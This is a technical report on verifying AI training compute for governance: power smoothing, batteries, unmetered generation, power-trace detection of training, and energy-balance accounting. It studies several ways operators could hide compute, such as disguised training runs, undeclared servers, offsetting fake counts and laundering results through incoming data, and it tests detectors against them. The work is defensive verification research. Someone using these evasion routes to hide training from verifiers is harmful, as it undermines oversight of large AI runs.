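A chip must run more slowly at lower voltage. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years costs $6,000 a year. At its full 700 watts it uses about 6,100 kWh a year, or roughly $610 of electricity at 10 cents per kWh. Slowing it by 10% therefore wastes about as much money as its annual electricity bill. An operator with plenty of power would rarely do that to save electricity, but a site with more chips than it can power has a better reason, since slowing them lets it run more at once. The main drawbacks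 of shorter number formats are engineering time and some risk to the model's accuracy.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier who could read the clock speed would also know the voltage, because each chip design has a table that sets one from the other. Re-execution checks the format of the declared work, but neither re-execution nor the clock speed reveals the format of hidden work.

A site with several kinds of chip raises a further problem, which Baker and colleagues illustrate with two servers. The first server's energy reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could run 200 of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, then claim to have run only 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. But an honest operator would normally give each server the job it does best, so a verifier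 could reject combinations of claims that imply this much wasted capacity.

### Why data centres smooth their power

Overhead and timing are harder to determine, because the operators of large training clusters already alter both on purpose. In training, thousands of chips compute at the same moment, stop to exchange results, and then compute again, so their power use dips together. Unrelated jobs in an ordinary data centre rise and fall at different times, so the total stays fairly steady. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* compares the two patterns. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. The dips can come every second or every few tens of seconds.

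Power stations can't follow changes that fast. According to Nvidia, they take one to 90 minutes to respond to a jump in demand. Regular swings can also match the natural frequency of a long transmission line or a turbine shaft, causing vibration to build up. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) lists premature damage to nearby generators among the risks. Malik's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that the swings also damage the operator's own equipment.

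Utilities therefore limit how a site's power demand can vary. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the usual limits. A utility may cap how quickly demand can rise or fall, how far it can fluctuate in the short term, and how much of the fluctuation can lie in a sensitive frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 cycles a second. These limits give operators a strong reason, unrelated to verification, to smooth their power use.

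### Three ways to smooth it

The quickest method to deploy is to run extra work on the chips during the dips in power use. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly, which monitors each GPU and starts extra matrix multiplications when its activity falls below a set level. The extra work has to stop when training resumes. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many CPU cores to read the GPU data every millisecond. A fault in the extra job could also crash the training job on the same GPU. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another software method, which relies on a new millisecond-scale signal of GPU activity.

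Chips can also smooth power in hardware. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can set a minimum power, how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip stays at the minimum after its work stops. The minimum can't exceed 90% of the chip's power limit, and short peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the limit. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, applying a 90% minimum to the recorded power of a large training job on H100s raised total energy use by 10.5%.

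Storage wastes much less energy. A capacitor or battery charges during the dips and discharges while the chips compute, so the grid supplies close to the average power. Nvidia's GB300 power supplies store 65 joules per GPU, and Nvidia reports that they cut peak demand on the grid by 30% in a language-model training test.

By a rough calculation, 65 joules per GPU would cover about half of the power swing in the 50,000-GPU example above. If each one-second cycle has 0.7 seconds of computing and 0.3 of communication, the average draw is 26.6 megawatts. To keep the grid supply at that level, storage has to provide another 8.4 megawatts during the 0.7 seconds of computing, which is 5.9 million joules, or about 118 joules per GPU. The simulations described below assume that power drops by only about 30% during communication, not 80%, in which case 44 joules per GPU would be enough. Newer GPUs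 draw more power and would need more storage. Nvidia's Rubin racks, which Nvidia lists as in full production, hold 400 joules per GPU, according to a news item on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

Unlike capacitors of this size, batteries can cover a pause of several seconds or the end of a job. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that sits between a rack and its supply. When the rack's power drops by 80% within milliseconds, the draw from the grid falls over about 30 seconds. The parts cost about $0.35 per watt, which the team estimates is less than 1.25% of the price of a GB200 rack at that scale.

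All of these methods have moved beyond the laboratory. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes supplementary workloads, power thresholds enforced by the GPUs, and on-site energy storage, all developed with industry partners. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) discusses much larger batteries, including Tesla's, that serve whole sites.

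### What smoothing adds to the overhead

Fill-in work and power floors both use energy that the declared training run doesn't explain. If a chip would normally average 350 watts, 10.5% more is about 37 watts, nearly as much as the 41-watt range of overhead measured on the A100. A verifier who allowed every operator 10.5% for smoothing would let them hide almost twice as much work as overhead alone allows, because an operator could switch the smoothing off and use the allowance for something else.

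The two methods affect an on-chip count differently. Fill-in work consists of real multiplications, so a perfect counter would include them. Suppose training averages 40% of a chip's rated speed and the fill-in work runs for 30% of the time at 79% of rated speed, the fastest fp16 rate in the A100 tests. The counter would show 64% of capacity, 1.6 times the training work. The electricity use would be consistent with that count, but neither would match the operator's declaration.

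A power floor raises the energy a chip uses, but it may not raise the operation count. Choukse and colleagues don't explain how the chip uses up the extra power. If it does so without arithmetic, the energy record looks the same as it would if the operation counter read low. The GB200 has a lifetime counter for its power-smoothing feature, because heavy use wears the feature out. That counter could help show how much energy went into smoothing, but it is on the chip, where the operator controls it.

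Wasted electricity limits how much an honest operator will smooth its power draw. In the 50,000-GPU example, keeping every chip at full power through the communication phase would add 32% to the energy used, while an energy store with 90% round-trip efficiency would add about 2.5%. On a two-GPU server, Jensen and colleagues' prototype used 19% less energy than fill-in work, though the GPUs were old and much of the gap came from the fill-in method's warm-up period.

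### What a battery can hide

A battery can only move a site's electricity use from one time to another, and it loses some energy in the process. If the battery can run the site for H hours and the verifier measures energy over T hours, the battery can shift the measured total by at most a fraction H/T.

A 100-megawatt site with a one-hour battery can store 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). The battery could run the whole site for half an hour, during which the grid meter would read zero. It could shift the metered total by about 4% over a day, when the site uses 2,400 MWh, but by only 0.14% over 30 days, which is less than the error of many utility meters. To hide 10% of a month's energy use, the operator would need a battery that could run the site for three days. Jensen and colleagues describe grid batteries as designed to supply power for hours, and rack batteries for smoothing need only a few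 minutes of capacity.

Even a three-day battery has to be charged, and if the operator charges it through the meter, the energy is still recorded, but in an earlier month. A verifier can remove most of the remaining doubt by reading the battery's charge at the start and end of each period. These readings matter because the charge can drift unintentionally. After a few hours without its control software, the battery in the *EasyRider* prototype had drifted to 62% full, against a target of 50%.

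Over a month, the battery's losses matter more than the shifting. If the site cycles its 100 MWh battery once a day at 90% efficiency, it loses about 10 MWh a day, or 0.4% of its consumption, so the grid meter reads higher than what the chips used. An operator who falsely claimed 80% efficiency could attribute another 10 MWh a day to losses. That is about 420 kilowatts on average, enough to run some 230 Rubin GPUs. Meters on both sides of the battery would measure the loss directly, so the verifier wouldn't need to rely on the operator's figure.

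Storage is much better at hiding the pattern of power over time, including the recognisable rhythm of training that a verifier might look for. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concede that a large enough store would flatten the load and defeat their method, which they tested on simulated data. The store wouldn't slow training, but the operator would have to buy power electronics big enough for the full swing in power and replace parts worn out by constant cycling. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the wear is modest. In their model, the battery would last about 60 years on a measured H100 power trace and about ten years on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings.

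A meter between the energy store and the chips would still record the power swings, because the storage in Nvidia's racks changes only the load on the grid, as eeNews Europe's *Nvidia details AI power supply adds Innoscience GaN* explains. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store serves a whole building or a row of racks, either meter can be well away from the chips. If it sits inside the rack, as in the GB300, the verifier needs a meter inside the rack.

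Operators also have reasons to move whole jobs to another hour. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes AI sites that reduce their power use when demand on the grid peaks, while protecting their most important work. The daily pattern of electricity use then looks irregular, but the monthly total still includes all the work.

### Electricity that bypasses the meter

A grid meter does not record electricity generated on site. Data centres have traditionally used generators and batteries to keep running when the grid fails, though Microsoft writes that its newest AI sites have a grid supply reliable enough to do without this backup for GPUs. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an economic analysis of American sites, finds that getting power sooner matters more than what the energy costs. A developer who would otherwise wait years for a grid connection therefore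 has a good reason to install gas turbines.

On-site power is expensive to run for long periods. The blogger occamedge explains in *Dark Gigawatts* that manufacturers build standby generators for a limited number of backup hours, so an operator who runs them around the clock exceeds their design limits.

A 10-megawatt supply that bypasses the grid meter would provide 7,200 MWh over 30 days, which even a meter accurate to 0.1% would not record. At Rubin's 0.45 pJ per fp16 operation and 40% of its rated speed, that energy is enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold.

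Fuel records could reveal a generator of this size. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kWh, and a generator turns around 40% of that into electricity. Generating the 7,200 MWh would take 1.8 million litres, or two 30,000-litre tanker loads a day. A gas generator would burn about 18,000 MWh of gas, which would appear on the supplier's meter. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying an average of 10 megawatts takes around 40 megawatts of panels even in a sunny place. They would cover most of a square kilometre and be visible in satellite images. Fuel records are weaker evidence under a treaty because the state under inspection may also control the fuel company.

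Comparing the coolant's heat with the metered electricity doesn't depend on suppliers. If the meters recorded 90 megawatts, an unmetered 10 megawatts would make the heat 11% higher than the metered electricity, well above the 6% error of ordinary sensors. An unmetered 3 megawatts would be too small to detect without better thermometers. The comparison also fails if the operator cools the extra chips with a separate system that the verifier doesn't measure.

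The remaining option is to trace the wiring on site. A room with 10 megawatts of undeclared chips would need transformers, switchgear and pumps sized for that load, and these are harder to conceal than a cable.

### False alarms for honest operators

Several honest practices can make a site use more energy than its declared work explains. Fill-in work and power floors add energy, a battery may be charging at the end of the day, and a company that processes customers' requests in small batches to respond quickly uses more energy per operation. Weather can also affect the comparison. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that throughput during one of its training runs varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

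The verifier's caution can cause false alarms too. In one version of compute accounting, the verifier converts the declared operations into chip-hours by assuming that the operator uses its chips efficiently. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation and an honest operator manages 40%, a fifth of the chip-hours are unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest using an achievable figure instead of a theoretical maximum, and helping the operator reach it. Another version estimates hardware operations from the electricity, so repeated operations look like hidden ones. For this, Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio of hardware to model operations, though they note that banning repetition entirely would make training more expensive.

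Checks on timing can also raise false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that an A100's power controller produces a slow oscillation, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, whenever the load varies. Bulk processing of customer requests can also repeat regularly enough to resemble training. They suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms for each facility. Compiling it would require access to the hardware, and the operator could disguise a training run by giving it one of the listed rhythms.

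A rule that operators declare the practice in advance could prevent many of these alarms. The table gives one possible set of declarations and the evidence that would test each.

| Honest practice | Effect on the record | What the operator would declare | What would test the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in work | More energy and more counted operations | The program and how long it ran | Re-execution of the program |
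| Power floor on the chip | More energy, possibly no more operations | Minimum power and delay settings | Energy tests with the floor on and off |
| Battery or capacitors | Shifted timing and some losses | Capacity, location, and charge at the start and end | Meters on both sides |
| Backup or on-site generation | Missing energy | Every generator and its running hours | Generator meters, fuel records, heat |
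| Slower clock | Fewer joules per operation | Clock settings | Re-execution at that speed, once a verifier can confirm the speed |
| Recomputed forward passes | More energy and more counted operations | Ratio of hardware to model operations | Re-execution with hardware counters |

Fill-in work is the hardest of these to accommodate. Choukse and colleagues note that it could be useful low-priority work instead of pointless multiplication, although saving and restoring that work's state would slow the smoothing. An exemption for fill-in work could therefore cover real computation. A rule could avoid this by requiring fill-in work to be a fixed, published program and counting its operations like any other declared work.

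Alternatively, a rule could favour energy storage, which adds no operations and wastes less energy. Operators may choose it anyway to save money. Jensen and colleagues calculate that cutting waste equal to 5% of a 30-megawatt cluster's electricity would save more than $1.3 million a year. With storage, a verifier would have to deal with smoother power and a few more meters, but it wouldn't need to decide which calculations ran only to keep the power steady.

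## What the pattern of power over time adds

A meter's monthly total is evidence of how much computation a site did. The hidden-compute bound uses only this total and not the power trace, a record of how the draw rises and falls, because an operator can vary the energy per operation from moment to moment, and two jobs with very different operation counts can produce identical traces. But Kimpson and colleagues expect the trace to help identify what kind of computation ran. This matters for the count too, because energy per operation depends on the kind of work.

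Suppose a site uses one megawatt-hour more than its declared work explains. That energy would cover 7.1 × 10^21 int8 multiplications of zeros at 0.51 pJ each, or 1.4 × 10^21 operations in a working language model at the 2.53 pJ measured for the Pythia layer. The drop in β from 0.34 to 0.071 depended on assuming the operations came from a working language model, and a power trace could give the verifier some evidence for that. Signs of training in the trace would also make a floating-point format likely, though none of the studies below tried to identify the format.

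A verifier also needs some reason to think a chip is training a model before applying a formula calibrated only on training jobs, such as the one in *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

### The rhythm of training

The power dips that operators try to smooth are also the clearest sign of a large training run. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains that the chips stay in step because none can start the next round until all have finished the current one. This cycle often repeats about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle a second.

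The depth of the dips varies a lot. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes a 60-second recording of one server fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further. The server mostly drew about 82% of its rated power but spent 12% of the time near 25%. Newkirk and colleagues recorded a similar square wave on eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, with power dropping on all eight together. Jensen and colleagues report that large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

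Serving customers' requests has no such shared beat. A server handles many requests at once and adds new ones as others finish, so the amount of work changes at every step. Training also runs closer to the chips' limits. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of rated power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for serving requests.

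Slow meters don't capture the rise and fall in power during training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training looks like a large, steady industrial load at hourly resolution. A half-hourly billing meter would show much the same thing.

With more frequent power readings, a verifier could also compare sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when one training job spans several campuses, power use at each campus rises and falls in sync. If a verifier saw this at two sites, it would have reason to ask whether they share a training run. The sites' separate energy totals wouldn't show the matching pattern.

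### Finding the rhythm in a whole site's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on simulated traces because companies keep site-scale power measurements private. They took their model of training's power use from Ko and Zhu, who had fitted it to published measurements. In this model, power use follows a cycle that repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during communication.

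In each simulated site, one large training run uses 90% of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison site, customer requests replace the large run. The verifier has five minutes of meter readings and must decide which site produced them.

This would be easy if the rhythm stayed constant, but an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that researchers use to follow drifting tones in sonar recordings and in searches for gravitational waves:

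1. Cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping windows of 16 seconds.
2. In each window, measure how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Score each frequency by L, the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that window.
4. Choose one frequency per window so that the path through all the windows has the highest total score, subtracting one point for every step the path moves up or down.

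The final score is:

V = (sum of L along the path − number of steps moved) / number of windows

A frequency 2.7 times as strong as the median earns one point. The path can follow the training rhythm as it drifts and still score highly. Fluctuations from customer requests jump between frequencies, so a path that followed them would lose most of its points for moving so much. In one example, a site serving customers scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set that threshold so that only 1% of sites without a large training run would exceed it.

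The experiment used 200 simulated traces of each type. The tracker caught every training run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm didn't wander, but 59% when it wandered by 0.1 cycles a second and 23% when it wandered by 0.4.

The weakest part of the simulation is its model of customer traffic, which Kimpson and colleagues designed themselves and haven't compared with measured traces. If real traffic fluctuates more regularly than the model's, the threshold would be too low and honest sites would set off more alarms. They suggest setting the threshold from each site's own records of periods without training.

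### The meter this takes

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the meter catches a one-second cycle at the same point every time and the power appears constant. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because every reading blends one high phase with one low phase. If the meter filters out fast changes before it takes each reading, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

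Rack meters that read about once a second are accurate enough for a monthly total but too slow to capture the oscillations in a power trace. The trace needs much less accuracy, because a meter that always reads 5% low would shrink every oscillation by the same proportion, and dividing by the median cancels that out. Random meter noise was also tiny in the simulation compared with the fluctuations from customer requests. The verifier could therefore use a fast, imprecise meter for the trace and a slow, accurate one for the total.

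Equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken the signal, even if it doesn't flatten the load completely as a large battery could. Suppressing half the oscillation near the training frequency barely affected the tracker, but suppressing 90–100% of it at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles per second cut detection to 45–63%.

### Recognising the work of one chip

A single chip doesn't have to wait for other chips, so its power draw varies much less over each training cycle. When Kimpson and colleagues ran training on one A100, the cycle changed its 370-watt draw by only a few watts. Single-chip studies therefore use much faster probes to look for other features.

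Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU from the H100's generation, and made five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. They recorded 17 open language models, each answering requests and undergoing three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and sitting idle. They recorded each case ten times, for a total of 930 traces.

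They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 30 features of each trace. Most of the features describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. The classifier first determines whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common category.

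The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current during the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters at the end of each step. The current dips because memory speed limits this operation. Almost all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% at roughly 38,000 samples a second, 1/256 of the original sampling rate.

This probe senses only changes in current, not the steady level, so its readings can't give a total in joules. A verifier who wanted to know both the kind of work and the amount would also need an energy meter on the same cable.

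Rahman and Tajdari tested much slower readings, the nine that Nvidia chips always report, on nine GPU models. Across about 1,400 runs, their random forest distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it also flagged as training about 3% of the windows that contained none. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment on a site with 10,000 chips serving customers.

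Their readings came only once a second, which was too slow for the site-level tracker, but they also included memory use, clock speeds and data traffic, which an electricity meter doesn't record. The 98.2% result therefore doesn't predict how well a power meter alone would do, and it depends on readings that pass through the operator's hardware. For 49 jobs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. A verifier would need this sort of outside check on a larger scale.

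### Looking for undeclared work instead of training

A classifier must be trained on examples of the activity it should detect, and an operator may do something those examples don't cover. Kimpson instead trained a monitor only on the declared jobs, which were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and tested it on an H200. The monitor scores each five-second window by how much it differs from those jobs, and raises an alarm when the scores of three out of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold.

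Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current at about 200,000 samples a second. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median detection delay was three seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A classifier trained on examples from the same chip also caught every episode, but it raised three false alarms in about half an hour of text generation.

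That half hour was all the declared text generation in the test, since the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. The monitor's false-alarm rate on a busy chip could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. But a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at the same time, so a verifier could probably ignore scattered alarms, although nobody has tested that.

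Two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp didn't transfer well to new kinds of declared work when Kimpson applied them. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed the hardest hidden training run.

The monitor has to account for every declared job, and leaving one out can cause two faults. When its recordings covered only text generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the verifier would notice at once. When the threshold allowed for idle periods but the model of declared work did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A verifier can find the second fault by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of that training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

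Recording the declared work once isn't enough either. A model fitted to a few minutes of recordings from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### When the operator disguises training

All four studies also tested their methods against operators who try to disguise training. The table shows how often each method still caught training in the hardest case.

| Study | Signal | Disguises tested | Detection in the hardest case |
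|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site power | 8 | 27% of five-minute windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one H200 | 4 | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip readings | 20 | 43–87% |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200 | 5 | At least 99.9% of windows |

Kimpson's figure is the highest, but the disguises in that test weren't tuned to beat the monitor. In the hardest cases for Rahman and Tajdari, the operator had a copy of an earlier version of the classifier.

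A real run lasts for weeks, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive five-minute windows. For each window, they calculated p, the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high, and multiplied a running total by 1/(2√p). A typical honest window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7, while one that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, which should keep the chance of ever flagging an honest site to about 0.1%.

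With the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the rest, because their scores were too close to those of an honest site.

That disguise didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In small tests on a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after retuning the training settings. A variant that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more. These figures might differ for a frontier model. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, so a run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long on the same chips.

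The extra work of disguising a run makes its energy total more informative. The strongest disguise would raise a run of 10^25 operations to about 1.9 × 10^25, so the operator would have to explain nearly twice as much electricity.

### Other work that looks like training

The site-level tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector that uses eight features instead of one on five simulated loads that weren't training a model. The loads included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, customer requests arriving at regular intervals, and a job that did all the work of training and then discarded the result. The detector labelled each of the five as training in at least 97% of traces.

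Some of these confusions should matter less on a large site. The power controllers in separate chips oscillate independently, so their combined swing grows with the square root of the number of chips. The swing from training grows in proportion to the number of chips, because their power draw rises and falls together. On 10,000 chips, the controllers' combined swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, and the training swing would be 10,000 times that of one chip.

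An operator may also have permission for smaller training runs. The tracker would detect their rhythms, but it can't measure a run's size, so the verifier would have to go back to the energy total, which is consistent with a wide range of counts.

The tracker can also miss training, because it searches only for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 a second and some runs take tens of seconds per step. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer windows, but training that doesn't keep its chips in step would need a different method. Kimpson's monitor is limited too, because an alarm means only that the work wasn't declared. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared non-AI programs, so an alarm would start an inquiry rather than prove a violation.

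### What a trace gives away

Power measurements detailed enough to reveal the kind of work can also expose an operator's secrets. Some of the attacks that Gargiulo and Kulp cite recovered a model's parameters as well as its design, and others reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which parts of a model were active. According to the write-up of the Jetson experiment, extracting parameters would probably be much harder in practice than estimating operations, but an AI company is unlikely to accept that as a guarantee.

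The risk depends heavily on how often the instrument takes a reading. The last column below is a rough judgement.

| Record | Readings per meter | What the verifier can learn | What else it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy register | 2 a month | Total energy | Rough scale of the work |
| Billing meter | 48 a day | Daily pattern | Busy and quiet hours |
| Site meter at 2 readings a second | 172,800 a day | Whether a training rhythm is present | Length of each training step, and when runs start and stop |
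| Current probe at 200,000 samples a second | 17 billion a day | Whether one chip is doing only declared work | Possibly the model's design |

The length of a training step would interest a competitor, but it depends on the model's size, the batch size, the network and the chips, so it doesn't identify any of them. Rahman and Tajdari make a similar case for their once-a-second readings, which contain no model parameters or training data.

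A verifier could also avoid keeping the raw signal. The site-level tracker reduces five minutes of readings to one score, and Kimpson's monitor reduces each five-second window, about a million samples, to 25 numbers. A sealed device could do these calculations on site, erase the samples and show an inspector only the result. The operator would then want to check the device's program as well as its hardware.

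## Matching a facility's electricity to the operations its chips report

A power trace can suggest what kind of work ran, but it can't show whether the chips' counts include all the computation done at the site. Compute accounting checks this by comparing the total computation the facility could have done with the work that accounts for it. The utility meter also measures power used by equipment that no counter covers, such as a rack the operator didn't disclose.

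### The energy balance

For a whole site, the balance is:

metered energy = PUE × (reported operations × energy per operation + overhead energy)

Here the overhead is the energy servers use regardless of how much they compute, including the energy for idle chips, fans and network cards. PUE then accounts for cooling and power conversion.

Suppose a site has 1,250 servers with eight H100s each. Over 30 days the counters report 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about what the 10,000 chips would do at half their rated speed. If each operation adds 1 pJ, the arithmetic uses 3.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kilowatt-hours). If each server also draws 2.5 kilowatts of overhead, that adds 2.25 GWh. With a PUE of 1.2, the utility meter should record about 7 GWh. The 1 pJ and 2.5 kilowatts are round numbers for illustration, but together they imply 6.5 kilowatts per server, which is within the range Newkirk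 and colleagues measured during training.

Each row of the table gives one possible error and how large it would have to be to explain, on its own, a reading 1.4 GWh above or below that figure.

| Possible cause | Meter reads 8.4 GWh | Meter reads 5.6 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation count | Counters missed 4.2 × 10^24 operations | 4.2 × 10^24 counted operations never ran |
| Wrong list of equipment | 250 undeclared servers, working like the others | About 250 declared servers were switched off or absent |
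| Wrong energy per operation | 1.3 pJ instead of 1 | 0.67 pJ instead of 1 |
| Wrong PUE | 1.43 instead of 1.2 | Impossible, since PUE can't be below 1 |
| Unmetered supply | None | 1.9 megawatts on average, for example from on-site generators |

The same surplus electricity could power more operations on chips that were already running. The 250 undeclared servers would do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations at half speed, compared with 4.2 × 10^24 if the running chips had done the work and their counters had missed it. The difference arises because the undeclared servers need overhead power of their own.

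An electricity surplus has more innocent explanations than a deficit, including hot weather and data-heavy jobs. A deficit this large is harder to explain innocently, unless the operator has switched to a shorter number format that uses less energy per operation.

Opposite errors also cancel, as when an operator reports fake operations to cover hidden work that uses as much energy as they would. A verifier can make this harder by comparing electricity with reported operations in each rack separately, so that the operator has to match the fake and hidden work in every rack. Rack meters would also locate a dead counter quickly, because its rack would use far more electricity than its reported operations could explain.

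Even a perfect energy balance does not show what the operations were for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reports 80% of its computing as serving customers and 20% as training, when the whole site is training one model. If the total count is accurate, the energy balance will probably look reasonable despite the false breakdown. The paper proposes adding up the counts of all the chips working on a job in a secure log that also records the data entering from outside. Without a record of incoming data, an operator could do part of a training run elsewhere and bring in the results as ordinary data, which the paper calls FLOP laundering.

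An unexplained gap would therefore start an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification. It could then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency recounts the material at a nuclear facility when its records are inconsistent. Further steps would reveal more of the operator's private information, and in extreme cases the verifier could demand that the site shut down during the investigation.

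### Three ways to decide what the declared work explains

Baker and colleagues describe three versions of compute accounting that use sensors outside the chips. All three assume that the verifier has separately checked that the declared work ran, for example through re-execution.

**Counting chip-hours.** The verifier counts the hours in which chips were active, then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

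chip-hours explained = declared model operations / (rated operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Counting the hours is fairly easy, because a meter on the power strip feeding a server shows when it was busy, and the industry already bills customers by the chip-hour. Deciding what utilisation to assume is harder. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

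Suppose the 10,000 H100s were active for the whole month, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares 9 × 10^24 model operations. If the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, that work accounts for 5.1 million chip-hours, leaving 2.1 million, or 30%, unexplained. If the operator achieved only 35%, the declared work would have taken the whole month, and the gap would be a false alarm. If it achieved 70%, the work would have taken 3.6 million chip-hours, leaving another 3.6 million available for hidden work, of which the verifier would question only 2.1 million.

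Records of similar training runs can narrow the range of plausible utilisation. A theoretical model of the job can too, though Baker and colleagues still expect significant error from it. A trustworthy on-chip counter would help much more, because dividing its count by the number of operations the chip could have done at its rated speed gives the utilisation directly. The rated speed is also uncertain if the chip's manufacturer might be helping the operator cheat. In that case the verifier could compare the chip with known ones or scan its circuits.

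**Estimating hardware operations from power.** This method converts the chips' energy into hardware operations, then limits how many hardware operations the operator may use for each model operation. The declared work explains:

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × permitted ratio of hardware to model operations

If the 10,000 chips draw 600 watts each on average, they use 1.56 × 10^13 joules in the month. If the verifier can show only that the energy per operation was between 0.8 and 1.6 pJ, the chips did between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 hardware operations. Recomputing every forward pass once would bring the ratio of hardware operations to model operations to 4/3, so the declared 9 × 10^24 model operations would explain 1.2 × 10^25 hardware operations. That covers the low end of the range, but at the high end more than a third of the operations remain unexplained.

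Comparing electricity use with reported operations is the most natural way to check an on-chip count, because both reflect the operations the hardware performs. It should also work better for serving customers than for training, since a finished model normally has no forward passes to recompute and the ratio is 1. Its main weakness is that the energy per operation is uncertain.

The verifier can't make the most cautious assumptions of both methods at once. For training, the most cautious chip-hour estimate assumes the highest achievable utilisation, while the most cautious energy estimate assumes no repeated operations. Baker and colleagues point out that these assumptions are inconsistent, because the most efficient training runs repeat some operations.

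To match physical signatures, the verifier works out what pattern of power draw or network traffic each declared job should produce, then counts the chip-hours that show that pattern. It can get the pattern by running the job on similar chips it controls or by asking the operator to derive it from the job's design. The similar chips may come from the operator's own country, though, and could have hidden features that change how they behave.

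An operator might also finish a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, which would free up time for hidden work. Baker and colleagues don't know whether this is possible and recommend testing it. The nearest existing experiment tested Kimpson's monitor for undeclared work on one chip with a few kinds of declared job. A large company runs many more kinds of job, and its engineers change them often, so keeping the list of signatures up to date would take a lot of work.

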